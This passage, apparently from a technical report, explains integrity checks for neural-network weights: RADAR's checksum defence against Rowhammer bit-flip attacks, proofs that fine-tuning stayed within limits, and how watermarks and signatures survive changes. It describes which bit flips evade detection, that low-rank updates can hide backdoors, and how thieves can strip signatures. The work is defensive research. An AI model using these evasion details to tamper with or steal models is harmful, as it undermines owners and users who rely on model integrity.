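A signature check before loading cannot detect changes that happen later in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) showed in *RADAR* that ten well-chosen bit flips reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights from 69.79% to 0.18%.

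The attack they studied uses gradients to find the bits that do the most damage when flipped, and in ResNet-18 it selected a weight's top bit 91% of the time. In the usual signed 8-bit integer format, the top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns a weight of 5 into −123.

RADAR divides the weights into groups and adds up each group. From the total M it keeps two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

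The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. If M is 300, S_A is 1 and S_B is 0. If an attacker changes a 5 in the group to −123, M falls to 172, so S_A becomes 0 and S_B becomes 1. The device recomputes both bits whenever it fetches the weights from main memory and compares them with copies stored on the processor chip. Li and colleagues assume the attacker cannot change these copies.

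Two flips in opposite directions would leave the total unchanged. RADAR makes this harder to exploit by using a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. It also forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory, so an attacker does not know which ones share a group.

In ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips. With 512 weights per group, the stored bits took up 5.6 kilobytes. RADAR added 1.8% to the time a simulated processor took to process an image, or 0.6% without spreading the groups across memory. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, added 9.7% and needed 36.4 kilobytes. RADAR sets every weight to zero in any group it detects as damaged. After ten flips, this restored accuracy to 61% with groups of 512 and to 66% with groups of 128.

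Unlike a file hash, RADAR can easily miss a small change. Flipping the second-highest bit changes the total by 64, which alters the stored bits only about half the time. Flipping the lowest bit alters them only about 1 time in 128. Li and colleagues argue that these flips do less damage. In ResNet-20, a smaller network, an attacker needed about 30 flips of the second-highest bit to match the effect of 10 flips of the top bit. Storing a third bit for each group lets RADAR detect flips of the second-highest bit too.

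Weights encrypted in memory still need such a check. *Tessera* (2026), a chip design that decrypts weights as it uses them, leaves integrity checks to future work. An attacker who can write to the memory could flip encrypted bits to corrupt the decrypted weights without being detected.

### Proving that fine-tuning stayed within a limit

Fine-tuning changes a model's hash completely, whether the user adjusts the weights slightly or replaces them all. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes a proof that shows how far the new model is from its base without revealing the new weights.

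The base model's developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the original weights. The person who fine-tunes the model publishes a commitment to the new ones, along with a proof that the difference between them is within a limit chosen by the verifier, such as a regulator. The limit can apply to any of three quantities, calculated separately for each table of weights:

- The norm is the overall size of the change, found by squaring the change in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root.
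- The rank is the number of independent rows in the table of changes. LoRA with thin tables 8 numbers wide gives a rank of at most 8.
- The sparsity limit is the number of weights that may change at all.

Two changes of the same size can differ in the other two respects, as these examples with four weights show.

| First row of changes | Second row of changes | Norm | Rank | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
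| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

To check the norm, the protocol repeatedly adds up all the changes with randomly chosen plus and minus signs. A large change tends to give large totals, so the verifier accepts only if every total is below a threshold. To check the rank, the prover must write the change as a sum of at most r simple products, and the verifier tests this equation at a random point. A false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³. To check sparsity, the prover commits to a hidden list of changed weights, and random weighted sums reveal any change missing from the list.

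Shang and colleagues tested each proof on a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, with changes that broke the limit.

| Limit | Actual change | Rejected | Proof size | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 1.5 times the limit | 498 of 500 | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19 s |
| Rank 8 | Rank 16 | 500 of 500 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 29 s |
| 100 weights changed | 500 weights | 500 of 500 | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49 s |

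Proofs stayed the same size for tables of 1 million to 67 million weights, but took longer to produce for larger tables. For the table above, a general-purpose proof of the norm limit would have taken about 11 hours instead of 19 seconds.

The 99.6% rejection rate for the norm limit does not fit the published formula. With 40 random totals and the stated error rate of 0.005, the threshold is 4.4 times the norm limit. A change 1.5 times the limit would produce a total that large only about 0.3% of the time, so at least one of the 40 totals would exceed the threshold in about 13% of trials. The test may have used a different threshold.

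Shang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA at rank 8 and produced proofs for 73 tables of weights. The proofs totalled 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of changes. They took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. All 48 attention tables passed a rank limit of 8 and failed a limit of 4. The prototype only simulates the commitments used in the rank proof, so a finished system could be slower or faster.

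Rounding could also be a problem. The rank equation has to hold exactly, but someone who adds a LoRA update to stored weights normally rounds the results. The rounding errors are spread over the whole table and usually have a much higher rank than the update, so a practical system would have to allow for them.

A change can stay within these limits and still be harmful. A low-rank update can contain a backdoor, and the ten flips that ruined ResNet-18 would fall within a limit of 100 changed weights. Shang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model's behaviour as well.

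### The same six changes under three checks

The table compares a robust watermark, the developer's original signature and a proof of limited change, called a drift proof here. The old proof applies only to the old weights, so the drift-proof column shows the result if someone tried to produce a new proof for the altered model. "Measured" means that the result comes from tests described here or in earlier sections, and "design" means that it follows from how the check works.

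| Change | Robust watermark | Signature | Drift proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | Still readable (design) | Fails (design) | Passes a rank or sparsity limit; norm depends on the bit (design) |
| 4-bit quantisation | Usually readable, but some trigger sets fail (measured) | Fails (design) | Fails rank and sparsity limits, and probably a tight norm limit (design) |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Some weight marks survive; text marks can fade (measured) | Passes for the base files if the update is stored separately; fails if merged into them (design) | Passes if the rank limit is high enough (measured) |
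| Full fine-tuning | Ranges from fully readable to mostly lost (measured) | Fails (design) | Usually fails rank and sparsity limits; passes a norm limit if the change is small (design) |
| Distillation | Weight marks disappear; some trained responses and text marks pass to the copy (measured) | Does not cover the new model (design) | Fails any useful limit (design) |
| Deleting the accompanying file | Still readable (design) | Nothing to check (design) | Nothing to check (design) |

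The entry for quantisation and the norm limit follows from the GPT-2 test, which used a limit of 3.0 for tables of about 2.4 million weights. That limit allows a typical change of 0.002 per weight. Rounding to 4 bits would stay within it only if the permitted values were less than 0.007 apart, so all the weights would have to lie between about −0.05 and 0.05.

### Exact detection, but only while the file is attached

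Like a plain file hash, a signature does not reduce the model's accuracy. Checking either one is exact for practical purposes, so nobody has to choose a threshold or estimate a false positive rate.

The signature is separate from the model, so a thief can delete it and upload the weights unsigned. The thief can also sign the copy with a new key, and that signature will verify, because it shows only who signed the files. The owner can search for files with the original hash, but the thief can avoid the search by changing a single bit.

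CoSAI lists protecting intellectual property among the benefits of signing. Its example is a company that signs all its models so that nobody else can release a model under the company's name. Signing helps against forgeries, but not against a copy that omits the company's name.

Deleting a model's signature does not help an attacker if the target, such as a hospital, rejects unsigned files. But an owner looking for stolen copies cannot rely on the signature, because a thief can delete it. A developer who wants to guard against both tampering and theft can embed a watermark and then sign the marked files. The watermark has to come first because embedding it changes the weights, which would invalidate an existing signature.
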